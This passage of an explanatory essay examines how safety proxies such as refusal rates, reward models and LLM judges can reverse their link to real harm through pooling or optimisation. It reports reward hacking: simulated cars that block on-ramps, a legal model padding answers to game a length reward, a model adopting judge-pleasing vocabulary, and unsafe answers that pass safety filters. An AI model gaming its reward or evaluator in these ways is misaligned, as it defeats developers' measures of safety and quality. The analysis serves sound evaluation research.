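# When a safety measure's link to the real outcome reverses

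## What it means for a safety measure to change direction

Developers can rarely observe the harm an AI system will do before they release it, so they rely on indirect measures. They count how many dangerous requests a language model (a program that learns to write text from large amounts of existing text) declines to answer. They score it on standard sets of test questions, or they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate its answers. They then use these scores to choose which version to release and which training method to keep. This assumes that a better score goes with less harm. It often does, but researchers have also reported cases in which the link holds under some conditions and reverses under others, so that models with better scores do more harm.

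Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from the streaming company Spotify, uses the example of a support bot that answers customers' tickets. Before the company ships a change to the bot, a second language model judges whether each reply in a sample resolves its ticket correctly under company policy. The company wants the customer's problem to be solved, and it counts a problem as solved if there is no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact within seven days. The judge's score is a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure in place of what they care about. The resolved ticket is the *outcome*, the thing the proxy stands for.

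Now suppose (this part is invented) that on password questions, replies with higher scores resolve more tickets, while on billing disputes, the judge gives higher scores to smooth, confident replies that leave the customer with the wrong answer. Password questions and billing disputes are then two *regimes*, or ranges of conditions within which the link between proxy and outcome is stable. A *reversal* is a change in the sign of that link from one regime to another.

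The same terms apply to safety. A refusal rate, the share of a set of requests that a model declines, is a proxy, and the harm the model causes in use is the outcome. Regimes may differ in how well the models perform difficult tasks (their capability), in how strongly training has optimized for a high score, or in the setting where people use the model. A good link is positive for the support bot, because higher scores should go with more resolved tickets, but negative for refusals, because more refusals should go with less harm.

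### Weaker, shifted or reversed

People often say that a measure "stopped working" without saying how, and the differences matter a good deal for what one should do next.

Random measurement error can weaken the observed link between a proxy and an outcome without changing its sign. In one of Schultzberg's worked examples, the true improvement in the judge's score accounts for 60% of the variation in the true improvement in resolved tickets, across many changes to the bot. But the company sees only noisy estimates of both improvements. Only 80% of the variation in its score estimates is real, and only 50% of the variation in its ticket estimates. Multiplying these shares by the true 60% gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the proxy seems to account for only 24% of the variation. A team that rejected the proxy on this evidence might be discarding a decent one.

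A measure's level can also shift while its direction stays the same. If the company installs a stricter judge that scores every version of the bot ten points lower, the versions with higher scores still resolve more tickets. The level of harm can shift too. A more capable model may do more harm than a less capable one at any given refusal rate, but within each group, the models that refuse more still do less harm.

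Shifts are harmless when they affect everything equally, and Schultzberg works out what happens when they do not. Suppose 65% of a new bot version's replies are good, 2.0 percentage points more than the old version's. The judge's ordinary errors, equal for both versions, shrink the measured gain to 1.7 points. But the new version also writes in a style whose good replies the judge passes 3 percentage points less often. This lowers its measured rate by 3% of 65%, or 1.95 points, so the company sees a loss of 0.25 points when the true change is a gain of 2. The judge still passes good replies more often than bad ones within each version, but the comparison between versions has the wrong sign. A larger test would make that result more precise without correcting it. A shift that affects only one group can therefore look exactly like a reversal to someone who compares across groups.

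### What the points on a graph can be

The correlation between refusal and harm depends on what each data point represents. In AI research, a point may be a model, a single response from one model, or one model at a particular step of its training. The correlation can be positive for one kind of point and negative for another. For example, more refusal could go with less harm across the training steps of every model, even if finished models that refuse more also tend to do more harm.

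The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an everyday hypothetical example of this. Coffee makes people nervous, so they do slightly worse on an intelligence test, but people with more education drink more coffee and also do better on the test. When one person takes the test repeatedly, their scores fall slightly the more coffee they drink, yet across many people, scores rise steeply with coffee consumption. Both trends are correct, because the first shows how another cup affects a given drinker and the second reflects what sort of people drink a lot of coffee.

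The sign of a correlation can also differ from one language model to another. Many models write out their working before they answer, and *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared features of that working with the accuracy of the answers. Within most models, shorter working went with higher accuracy, even among attempts at the same question, but stylistic features like length did not track accuracy consistently between models. For most models, accuracy was also higher when reviewing made up a smaller share of the working, but for Claude 3.7 on mathematics the trend was the opposite. The researchers therefore estimated each correlation within one model at a time and looked for patterns that recurred.

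Schultzberg notes that companies usually validate a judge by checking that it agrees with humans on single outputs, or by checking that a benchmark ranks whole models as people would. Either kind of evidence is easily mistaken for evidence about changes. A company deciding whether to ship a change needs to know whether past changes that raised the score also raised the outcome.

### Simpson's paradox

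Combining points from two regimes on one graph is the best-known way for a link to reverse, and it requires no change in how any model behaves. An invented example has four models, two weak and two strong.

| Model | Capability | Requests refused | Cases in which it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | weak | 0% | 2% |
| B | weak | 20% | 1% |
| C | strong | 30% | 30% |
| D | strong | 50% | 20% |

The model that refuses more does half as much harm as the other in the weak pair, and a third less in the strong pair. The *within-regime correlation*, computed among the models of one regime only, is −1 in both cases, because each pair has only two models and the one that refuses more does less harm. The *pooled correlation*, computed over all four models, is about +0.67. Without data on capability, an analyst would correctly calculate that models that refuse more tend to do more harm. Which correlation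 to use depends on what one wants to know, and therefore on what to hold constant when comparing models.

Simpson's paradox occurs when an association in a whole population appears, disappears or reverses once the population is divided into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Karl Pearson described the effect in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, long before it got its name. In Yule's case, two attributes have no association in either group but become associated when the groups' records are combined.

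Simpson's paradox takes its name from Simpson (1951), *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*. Simpson imagined a pack of cards that a baby had played with, so that some cards were dirty. Red cards were plain (not kings, queens or knaves) more often than black cards, both among the dirty cards and among the clean ones. In the whole pack there was no association between colour and plainness, and Simpson thought that the whole pack gave the sensible answer. He then used the same numbers to describe a medical treatment. Treated patients survived more often than untreated patients among men (about 61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%), but equally often when the two sexes were combined (50% against 50%). Simpson remarked that in this case one could hardly dismiss the treatment as worthless.

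In Simpson's own example, the pooled link vanishes rather than reverses. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, credits Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel with the first demonstration of a full reversal, in a 1934 logic textbook, and the mathematician Colin Blyth with coining the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, examine all 27 possible combinations of results for the comparisons in two groups and in their total. They call a vanishing link a "weak paradox" and reserve "paradox" for a change of sign. Blyth's formal definition requires a strict reversal in the total, so Simpson's example does not satisfy it.

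The distinction matters because AI papers use the name "Simpson's paradox" for all of these cases. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias makes other kinds worse. It found no sign of this across all contexts combined, but in ambiguous contexts alone, bias over physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability grew significantly. The researchers reasonably invoke Simpson's paradox, though pooling hid a link here rather than reversing one. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), on language understanding in African languages, has several cases in one data set. The researchers wanted to predict where a task would be difficult for a model from statistics of its internal representations. With language held fixed, one pooled correlation shrank from +0.296 to +0.061. Another went from +0.050 to −0.027, which meets the definition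 of a reversal, but both of these figures are too close to zero to base a decision on.

For a full reversal of this kind, the factor that divides the groups must be related to both the proxy and the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no reversal can occur if the factor is unrelated to the proxy, as when an experimenter gives a treatment to the same proportion of men and women. The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which reversals arose in at most 3% of tables with randomly chosen entries. That low rate is little reassurance when comparing AI models, because their data are far from random. A model's capability may well be related to both how much it refuses and how much damage it can do. Such a pattern seems to appear in the refusal data in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit of 32 models for biological risks.

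### The arithmetic of pooling

One formula shows how much of a pooled link comes from inside the regimes and how much from the differences between them. It uses covariance, which is the average, over all points, of one quantity's distance from its mean multiplied by the other's. Covariance has the same sign as the correlation; dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation itself. Write M for the measure (here the refusal rate), Y for the outcome (harm) and R for the regime. The law of total covariance is then

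Cov(M,Y) = E[Cov(M,Y|R)] + Cov(E[M|R], E[Y|R])

where E means an average and the bar means "within a given regime". The first term is the average of the covariances inside the regimes. The second is the covariance of the regimes' own averages, as if each regime were a single point.

In the example, the weak models refuse 10% of requests on average and do harm in 1.5% of cases. Each lies 10 points from the first average and half a point from the second, in opposite directions, so their covariance is −5. The strong models average 40% and 25%, and their covariance is −50. The mean of −5 and −50 is −27.5, and this is the first term. For the second, the averages over all four models are 25% and 13.25%. The weak pair lies 15 points below the one and 11.75 below the other, and the strong pair lies as far above both, so the term is 15 × 11.75 = 176.25. The sum is

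−27.5 + 176.25 = 148.75

which is also what one gets from the four models directly.

The pooled sign is the sign of the larger term, and a small gap in refusals between the two pairs is enough to reverse it. The strong pair refuses 30 points more on average than the weak pair. If that gap shrinks while the harm figures stay the same, the pooled covariance remains positive until the gap is under about 4.7 points. With no gap, the second term is zero and the pooled correlation is negative, as it is within each pair, but it is much weaker, at −0.22 compared with −1.

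Schultzberg uses the law to show that pooling can also create a link that is absent within each class. In an example with two classes of product change, the proxy is unrelated to the outcome within each class, but the class averages on both measures lie three standard deviations to either side of the middle. When the classes are pooled, the proxy appears to account for 81% of the variation in the outcome. Schultzberg considers the extreme case to be the common practice of validating a benchmark across models of widely different capability and then using it to judge small changes to a single product.

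### Rank correlation

Much of the research on safety measures reports Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, instead of the ordinary correlation used so far. Spearman's method replaces each value with its rank and then correlates the ranks. The result runs from −1, when two orderings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they are the same. The four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on refusals and 2, 1, 4, 3 on harm, which gives ρ = +0.6. Because ρ uses only ranks, one model with an enormous harm rate cannot dominate the result, but the step from 2% to 20% harm counts no more than the step from 1% to 2%.

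A rank correlation can change sign when data from different groups are pooled. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of how similarly a model represents two languages predicts how well the skill of picking out names in a text carries over from one to the other. Across 396 combinations of language pair and model, the rank correlation ρ was −0.18, so the measure seemed mildly misleading. Within each of the three models, ρ was positive (+0.60, +0.37 and +0.51). The model with by far the highest average on the measure was the worst at the task, and this difference between models outweighed the positive correlations within them.

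### Four explanations

Pooling is only one way a safety measure can come to point in the wrong direction. Researchers have given four explanations for the reversals they report. Each concerns particular data, and more than one can be true of the same case.

When training or selection optimises a proxy score hard enough, it begins to favour outputs that score well for the wrong reasons, and beyond some point a higher score brings a worse outcome. When models of different capability are plotted together, capability can raise both the proxy score and the harm, which gives the pooled correlation the opposite sign to the correlation among models of similar capability. The same property, such as a model's readiness to do what the user asks, may reduce harm in one setting and increase it in another, so the correlation between harm and a proxy for that property changes sign with the setting. Some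 reported reversals may be statistical accidents caused by few models, noisy scores or a search through many comparisons, and these would disappear in new data.

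## The view that optimisation turns a good measure into a bad one

A score can track quality well among ordinary outputs and still fail once a developer trains or selects for it, because the highest-scoring outputs are seldom ordinary. This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something. AI papers usually quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

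Both versions describe a link that disappears. A reversal is worse, because each further gain in the score then does damage.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. Choosing basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), can illustrate all four.

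*Regressional* Goodhart happens whenever the measure is imperfect. Some of the tallest candidates are less able than their height suggests, so a team chosen for height plays worse than its height would predict, though probably still better than a random team. *Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection picks cases unlike those in which people observed the link. For example, a person over eight feet tall may find it hard to run. In *causal* Goodhart, the person in charge acts on the measure itself. A coach who issues thick-soled shoes gets a taller team that plays no better. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits the measure, such as a candidate who puts lifts in his shoes.

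Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of these, and a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shows why. Suppose an output's score s is its true quality X plus random noise Z that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The expected quality of an output with score s is then

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

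where Var is the variance. If noise varies as much as quality does, the fraction is one half, so an output that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Noisier scores make the fraction smaller, but it never falls below zero. A higher score therefore always means higher expected quality, and noise of this kind cannot cause a reversal by itself.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on the tail of the noise, meaning how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. When huge errors are very rare, an extreme score usually requires real quality as well as a lucky error. Failure is more likely when huge errors are more common, because one is enough to produce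 an extreme score, and the top of the ranking fills up with mistakes.

### A worked example

*Best-of-n* sampling is the simplest way to optimise for a score. A language model writes n answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure without any further training.

In an invented example, the proxy score u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. True quality equals u for scores up to 0.9, but answers that score above 0.9 contain some trick that inflates the reward model's score, and their quality is 0. Across a random sample of answers, score and quality have a correlation of about +0.50, which many teams would find reassuring.

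The chance that none of n answers falls in the bad top tenth is 0.9^n. When none does, the best of them has an average quality of 0.9 × n/(n+1). Otherwise, the user gets an answer worth 0. The expected quality is therefore 0.9^n × 0.9 × n/(n+1) = n/(n+1) × 0.9^(n+1).

| Answers drawn (n) | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it comes from the bad top tenth | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
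| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 27% | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 57% | 0.344 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 81% | 0.157 |

In this small example of extremal Goodhart, quality peaks at n = 3. After that, the score keeps rising while quality falls, although neither the language model nor the reward model has changed. The +0.50 is still correct for a random sample of answers. But at n = 16 the user's answers are far from a random sample, because four in five come from the range where the score is wrong.

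### From GPT-3 to 2026

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure this curve carefully for reward models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold model's scores changed.

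They used two methods. One was best-of-n, and the other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To express how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 6 at n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score R followed

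R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning, the usual remedy, worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that regressional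 Goodhart with well-behaved noise could not have produced the fall in gold score.

The experiment's weakness is that it compared a small reward model's scores with those of a large one, the gold model, and not directly with what people want. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and had a reward model choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per question. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

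Yu and colleagues then trained a second network to recognise typical answers, using only answers to GSM8K questions, and subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer it classed as unusual. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose to 81.1%. On the hard reasoning tasks, choosing answers by the combined score gave 11.0% accuracy, while ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. These results fit the extremal account, since avoiding unusual answers prevented much of the damage. The reward model also seems to have been of little use on the hard tasks at high n.

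Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain. Ten times as much data adds about 2.3 to log M and so justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence, beyond which there is no further benefit. A developer can use this rule to judge when to expect gains to stop, but whether quality then stays flat or falls depends on the errors of the particular reward model.

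### Legal answers without an answer

A crude proxy can fail much faster than a learned one. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7.2%.

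The test results suggest that the model often ran out of space to answer, rather than getting worse at law. Before training, 90.0% of its responses included the required answer line, and afterwards only 10.9% did. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. The answer had to come last, so it no longer fitted once responses grew to fill the available space. On the roughly 35 questions that the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. This is weak evidence that it kept its legal ability, because on a smaller test set it answered only five questions and got one right.

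Whether this counts as a reversal depends partly on how one scores a missing answer. Accuracy treats it as wrong, but Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, that score fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, since a model that guesses scores close to zero to begin with. During training it stayed near zero, and its correlation with the proxy ended at −0.02, which they sensibly decline to read as a negative link. The proxy was useless from the start by that score, though it was harmful for a client who needs an answer.

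They could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had reached the length limit. Testing the same model with a higher limit would show which.

### How bad is bad enough?

In the worked example, quality starts to fall after n = 3, but at n = 6 it is still 0.410, slightly better than the 0.405 from a single draw. One could say that the proxy fails at n = 4, when quality first drops, or only at n = 7, when optimisation gives a worse result than a single draw.

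Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, choose the later point. They define *reward hacking* by two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under some base policy (the way the system behaves before optimisation). This excludes measures that were never any good. Second, the optimised policy must earn less true reward than the base policy.

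One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The aim is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving the two go together. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely and the drivers on the ramps never got anywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other settings:

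| Setting | True reward before optimisation | After optimising the proxy freely | After optimising it with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

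The last column comes from a theorem about how much improvement a correlated proxy can promise. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both rewards in units of their standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. It grows very quickly when the optimised policy does things that the base policy almost never did.

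The theorem is fairly informative in the worked example. For best-of-n, χ² is (n−1)²/(2n−1). At n = 3 the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.18 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.31. The guarantee holds through n = 4, and the actual benefit lasts through n = 6. So a correlation of +0.50 guarantees an improvement, but only for a very small amount of optimisation.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, not just changes in its individual actions. In their insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the original, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are equivalent.

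The results in the last column are probably too optimistic, since they use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward would hardly need a proxy. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a large reward model, as in the GPT-3 experiment. The researchers did not train on it directly because they found enough optimisation could exploit it too.

### Four shapes, and a theorem that needs repair

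Gain followed by loss is only one of the things that can happen. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible shapes for the curve of true quality as selection gets stronger. Simple invented relations between score and quality produce each of them under best-of-n:

| Shape | Quality of an answer with score u | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
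|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | u | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.889 | 0.941 |
| Gain, then loss | u up to 0.9, then 0 | 0.405 | 0.492 | 0.344 | 0.157 |
| Loss, then gain | 1 − u up to 0.9, then 1 | 0.595 | 0.508 | 0.656 | 0.843 |
| Immediate loss | 1 − u | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.059 |

Khalaf and colleagues call the third shape "reward grokking". Because this shape is possible, a disappointing first trial is not enough reason to give up on a proxy.

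These turning points are precisely connected to a reversal of correlation. Suppose that, instead of always taking the top answer, we multiply the probability of each answer by e^(λu), so that a larger λ favours high scores more strongly. The rate at which average quality changes with λ then equals the covariance of score and quality among the reweighted answers, so average quality turns where that covariance changes sign. In the worked example, the covariance is positive until λ reaches about 2.6 and negative beyond that, so the correlation does reverse when it is computed among the answers that users would actually receive.

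Khalaf and colleagues also claim in their Theorem 1 that quality can change direction at most once as optimisation increases. The theorem covers best-of-n and several related methods, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. If the theorem were right, a developer who had found a peak in quality would not need to look for another.

It is false as stated. Let quality be 1 when the score lies between 0.4 and 0.6 or is at least 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected quality under best-of-n is 0.6^n − 0.4^n + 1 − 0.99^n, which gives:

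| n | 1 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.093 | 0.182 |

Drawing a second answer raises quality slightly. With more draws, the winning score usually lies above the good middle band, so quality drops. With many more, some answer reaches the top 1%, and quality climbs again towards 1. Replacing the sudden jumps in quality with steep slopes would give nearly the same numbers, so the jumps don't explain why the curve turns twice.

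The proof relies on a result by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. Roughly, if one averages a fixed function over a family of distributions that shift steadily upwards, the average cannot change sign more often than the function does. But the function in the proof is quality multiplied by a term that depends on n, so it is not fixed, and Karlin's result does not cover it.

An extra condition repairs the theorem: quality must change direction at most once as the proxy score rises. To see why this is enough for best-of-n, write q′(u) for the slope of quality at score u. Integration by parts shows that expected quality changes with n at the rate

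∫ q′(u) × (−log u) × uⁿ du

over all scores from 0 to 1. The factor −log u is never negative, and uⁿ moves the weight towards higher scores as n grows. The part that multiplies uⁿ no longer depends on n, so Karlin's result applies. If the slope changes sign at most once, so does the rate. In general, expected quality can turn no more often than quality itself changes direction. In the counterexample quality goes up, down and up again, which is two changes of direction, and the curve duly turns twice.

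Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for predicting the shape from the slope of quality at the two ends of the scale, but it fails even under the extra condition. Suppose quality rises from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0 to 0.1, then declines steadily to 0. The rule predicts that expected quality will rise and then fall. But expected quality is 0.500 with one draw and 0.367 with the higher-scoring of two, so it falls from the start.

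How much this matters in practice depends on whether real reward models have several separate ranges of error, which seems quite possible. It does not affect the paper's experimental results. Khalaf and colleagues observed gain followed by loss with small reward models trained on noisy preferences, and when a proxy was at odds with the true reward throughout, the best policy was not to select at all. But their method for finding the turning point, HedgeTune, searches for only one, so it could return a peak that is not the highest.

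### When a safety filter lets errors through

Developers often combine two proxies. A safety model first rejects answers that it classifies as dangerous, and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the reward model's ranking can magnify the safety model's mistakes. The paper defines *safety hacking* as choosing an answer that passes the safety model but is unsafe.

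Suppose one answer in a hundred is unsafe, passes the filter and scores higher than every safe answer that passes. If N draws include at least one such answer, the selected answer will be unsafe. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 0.63 for 100 draws and 0.99 for 500. The chance of selecting an unsafe answer may be higher, because other unsafe answers can also score highest.

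A more accurate filter delays the problem but does not remove it. If only one answer in a thousand is of this kind, about 3,000 draws make an unsafe choice 95% likely. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model are arbitrarily small. The result depends on how the highest-scoring unsafe answers that the filter accepts compare with the highest-scoring safe ones, which the filter's overall accuracy does not measure.

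In a simulation, 1% of answers were unsafe but acceptable to the filter, and these had lower true quality and much noisier scores. The share of unsafe choices rose from about 2% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept the share near its starting level, so the ranking caused the increase.

The result was less dramatic with real language models. The researchers took 714 prompts from sets designed to provoke harmful answers and drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, ranked those that passed with a reward model called Beaver, and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite to determine which were actually unsafe. When at least one answer passed the filter, the chosen answer was unsafe 9.1% of the time with one draw and 13.4% of the time with 256.

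The unsafe choices fell into two groups. In the first, no safe answer had passed the filter. This group accounted for 1.6% at 256 draws and became rarer as the number of draws grew. In the second, a safe answer had passed, but an unsafe one outscored it. This group accounted for 11.7% and became more common. A different filter produced the same pattern, with a smaller overall rise.

The most telling test replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the answers, the filter and the safety labels unchanged. With Skywork, more selection reduced the share of unsafe choices from 9.1% to 6.8%, whereas with Beaver it had increased the share. This is strong evidence that how the reward model ranks errors determines whether more selection increases or reduces harm. However, the HarmBench classifier is an imperfect measure of safety, and results from prompts designed to cause trouble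 are weak evidence about everyday use.

Wachi and colleagues also study *coverage control*, which limits how far the final choice can concentrate on a few of the accepted answers. If κ is the unsafe share of accepted answers and C measures the concentration (1 means none), the chance of an unsafe choice differs from κ by at most √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)), however many answers one draws. With κ = 2.5% and C = 2, this guarantees only that the chance is no higher than about 18%, which is weak protection when just 2.5% of accepted answers are unsafe.

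Coverage control also cannot identify unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. It weakens the ranking's influence even when the ranking is helpful. With Skywork, the controlled method chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at 256 draws, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. The theory also assumes that answers are drawn independently. An AI agent that revises its work in response to the scores might find the filter's errors much faster, but Wachi and colleagues did not test this.

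### An imperfect measure need not reverse

A reward model can score every answer wrongly and still do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The ranking is still correct, so best-of-n chooses the same answers it would choose with the true reward. The same holds for any distortion that preserves the order of the answers. Even errors that change the order may only slow improvement, as the formula for normal noise shows.

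Wahi also argues that the danger does not depend only on how far a model moves from its original behaviour. A large change may lead to outputs that the scorer judges correctly, while a small one may be enough to concentrate outputs on a nearby flaw in the scorer. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change, so the score had become useless for measuring progress, although its link to precision had not reversed.

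In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) state the opposite view about as strongly as anyone. They argue that training never satisfies its objective perfectly, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are finite, and that the objective never perfectly captures the developer's intentions. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, they say, nobody can tell a harmless gap from one that turns harmful under strong optimisation. They think the harmful kind is plausibly the default. Because nobody can tell in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

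It is hard to dispute that the gaps exist, but the claim that reversal is the default is much less secure, because a gap causes a reversal only if the errors gather among the highest scores. The Skywork result shows that sometimes they do not, even when the filter lets many unsafe answers through. Maier and colleagues do have a point about the breaking point, since every method that has located one needed some measurements of the true outcome, whether from a gold model, an answer key or a second classifier. A correlation computed on ordinary outputs cannot replace these measurements, because ordinary outputs include very few of the ones that strong optimisation will select.

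## The view that reversals come from pooling models of unequal ability

A safety measure's link to real harm can also reverse when nobody has optimised for the measure. If more capable models refuse more often and also do more harm, refusals and harm will rise together across models, as they did for the four invented models in the opening section. The best real evidence comes from an audit of refusals.

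### Refusals and harm in 32 models

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* put the same 631 biological misuse requests to each of 32 models and recorded how often each model refused. It also recorded a harm rate, the share of all requests for which the model's answer passed every stage of an automated screen for danger. No laboratory checked the screen's judgements, so "harm" here means predicted harm.

Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 100% and harm rates from 0% to 50.7%. Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.05, which is close to zero. Five models refused more than 90% of requests, and none had a harm rate above 1.1%. Among the other 27, the correlation was +0.47 (95% confidence interval +0.11 to +0.73), so models that refused more tended to have higher harm rates.

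The researchers attribute the positive sign to capability, which they measure by the *valid rate*, the share of requests that get an answer in a usable form. Models that refused some requests had an average valid rate of 46.9%, against 28.1% for models that refused hardly any. The researchers also calculated the partial correlation between the valid rate and the harm rate, which measures the link between the two after removing whatever refusal can predict about each. It was +0.82.

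### Two factors in every harm rate

A refused request does no harm, so one can split any model's harm rate into two factors:

harm rate = (1 − refusal rate) × harm rate when complying

| Model | Refusal rate | Harm rate when complying | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 41.8% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 40.1% | 31.2% |

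If one model starts to decline more requests and answers the rest as before, its harm rate cannot rise. But a model that refuses more than another model can still have a higher harm rate if its answers are harmful often enough. GPT-5.2 answers only 57.7% of requests, so its harm rate would match DeepSeek-V3's if its answers were 1.73 times as likely to be harmful. The actual ratio is 1.71, so the two harm rates are almost equal. Gemini 3.1 Pro would match DeepSeek-V3 at a ratio of only 1.29, but its actual ratio is 1.64, so it has a higher harm rate than DeepSeek-V3 even though it refuses more.

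Among the 27 models, the share of requests answered varies by less than a factor of two, from 57.7% to 100%, while the harm rate when complying varies from 0% to 54%. Differences in refusal can therefore have little effect on the ranking, which depends mostly on what the models can do when they answer. The audit also has no model with a refusal rate between 42.3% and 92.2%, so it is poor evidence about models in that range.

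### Dropping the strict models does not hold capability fixed

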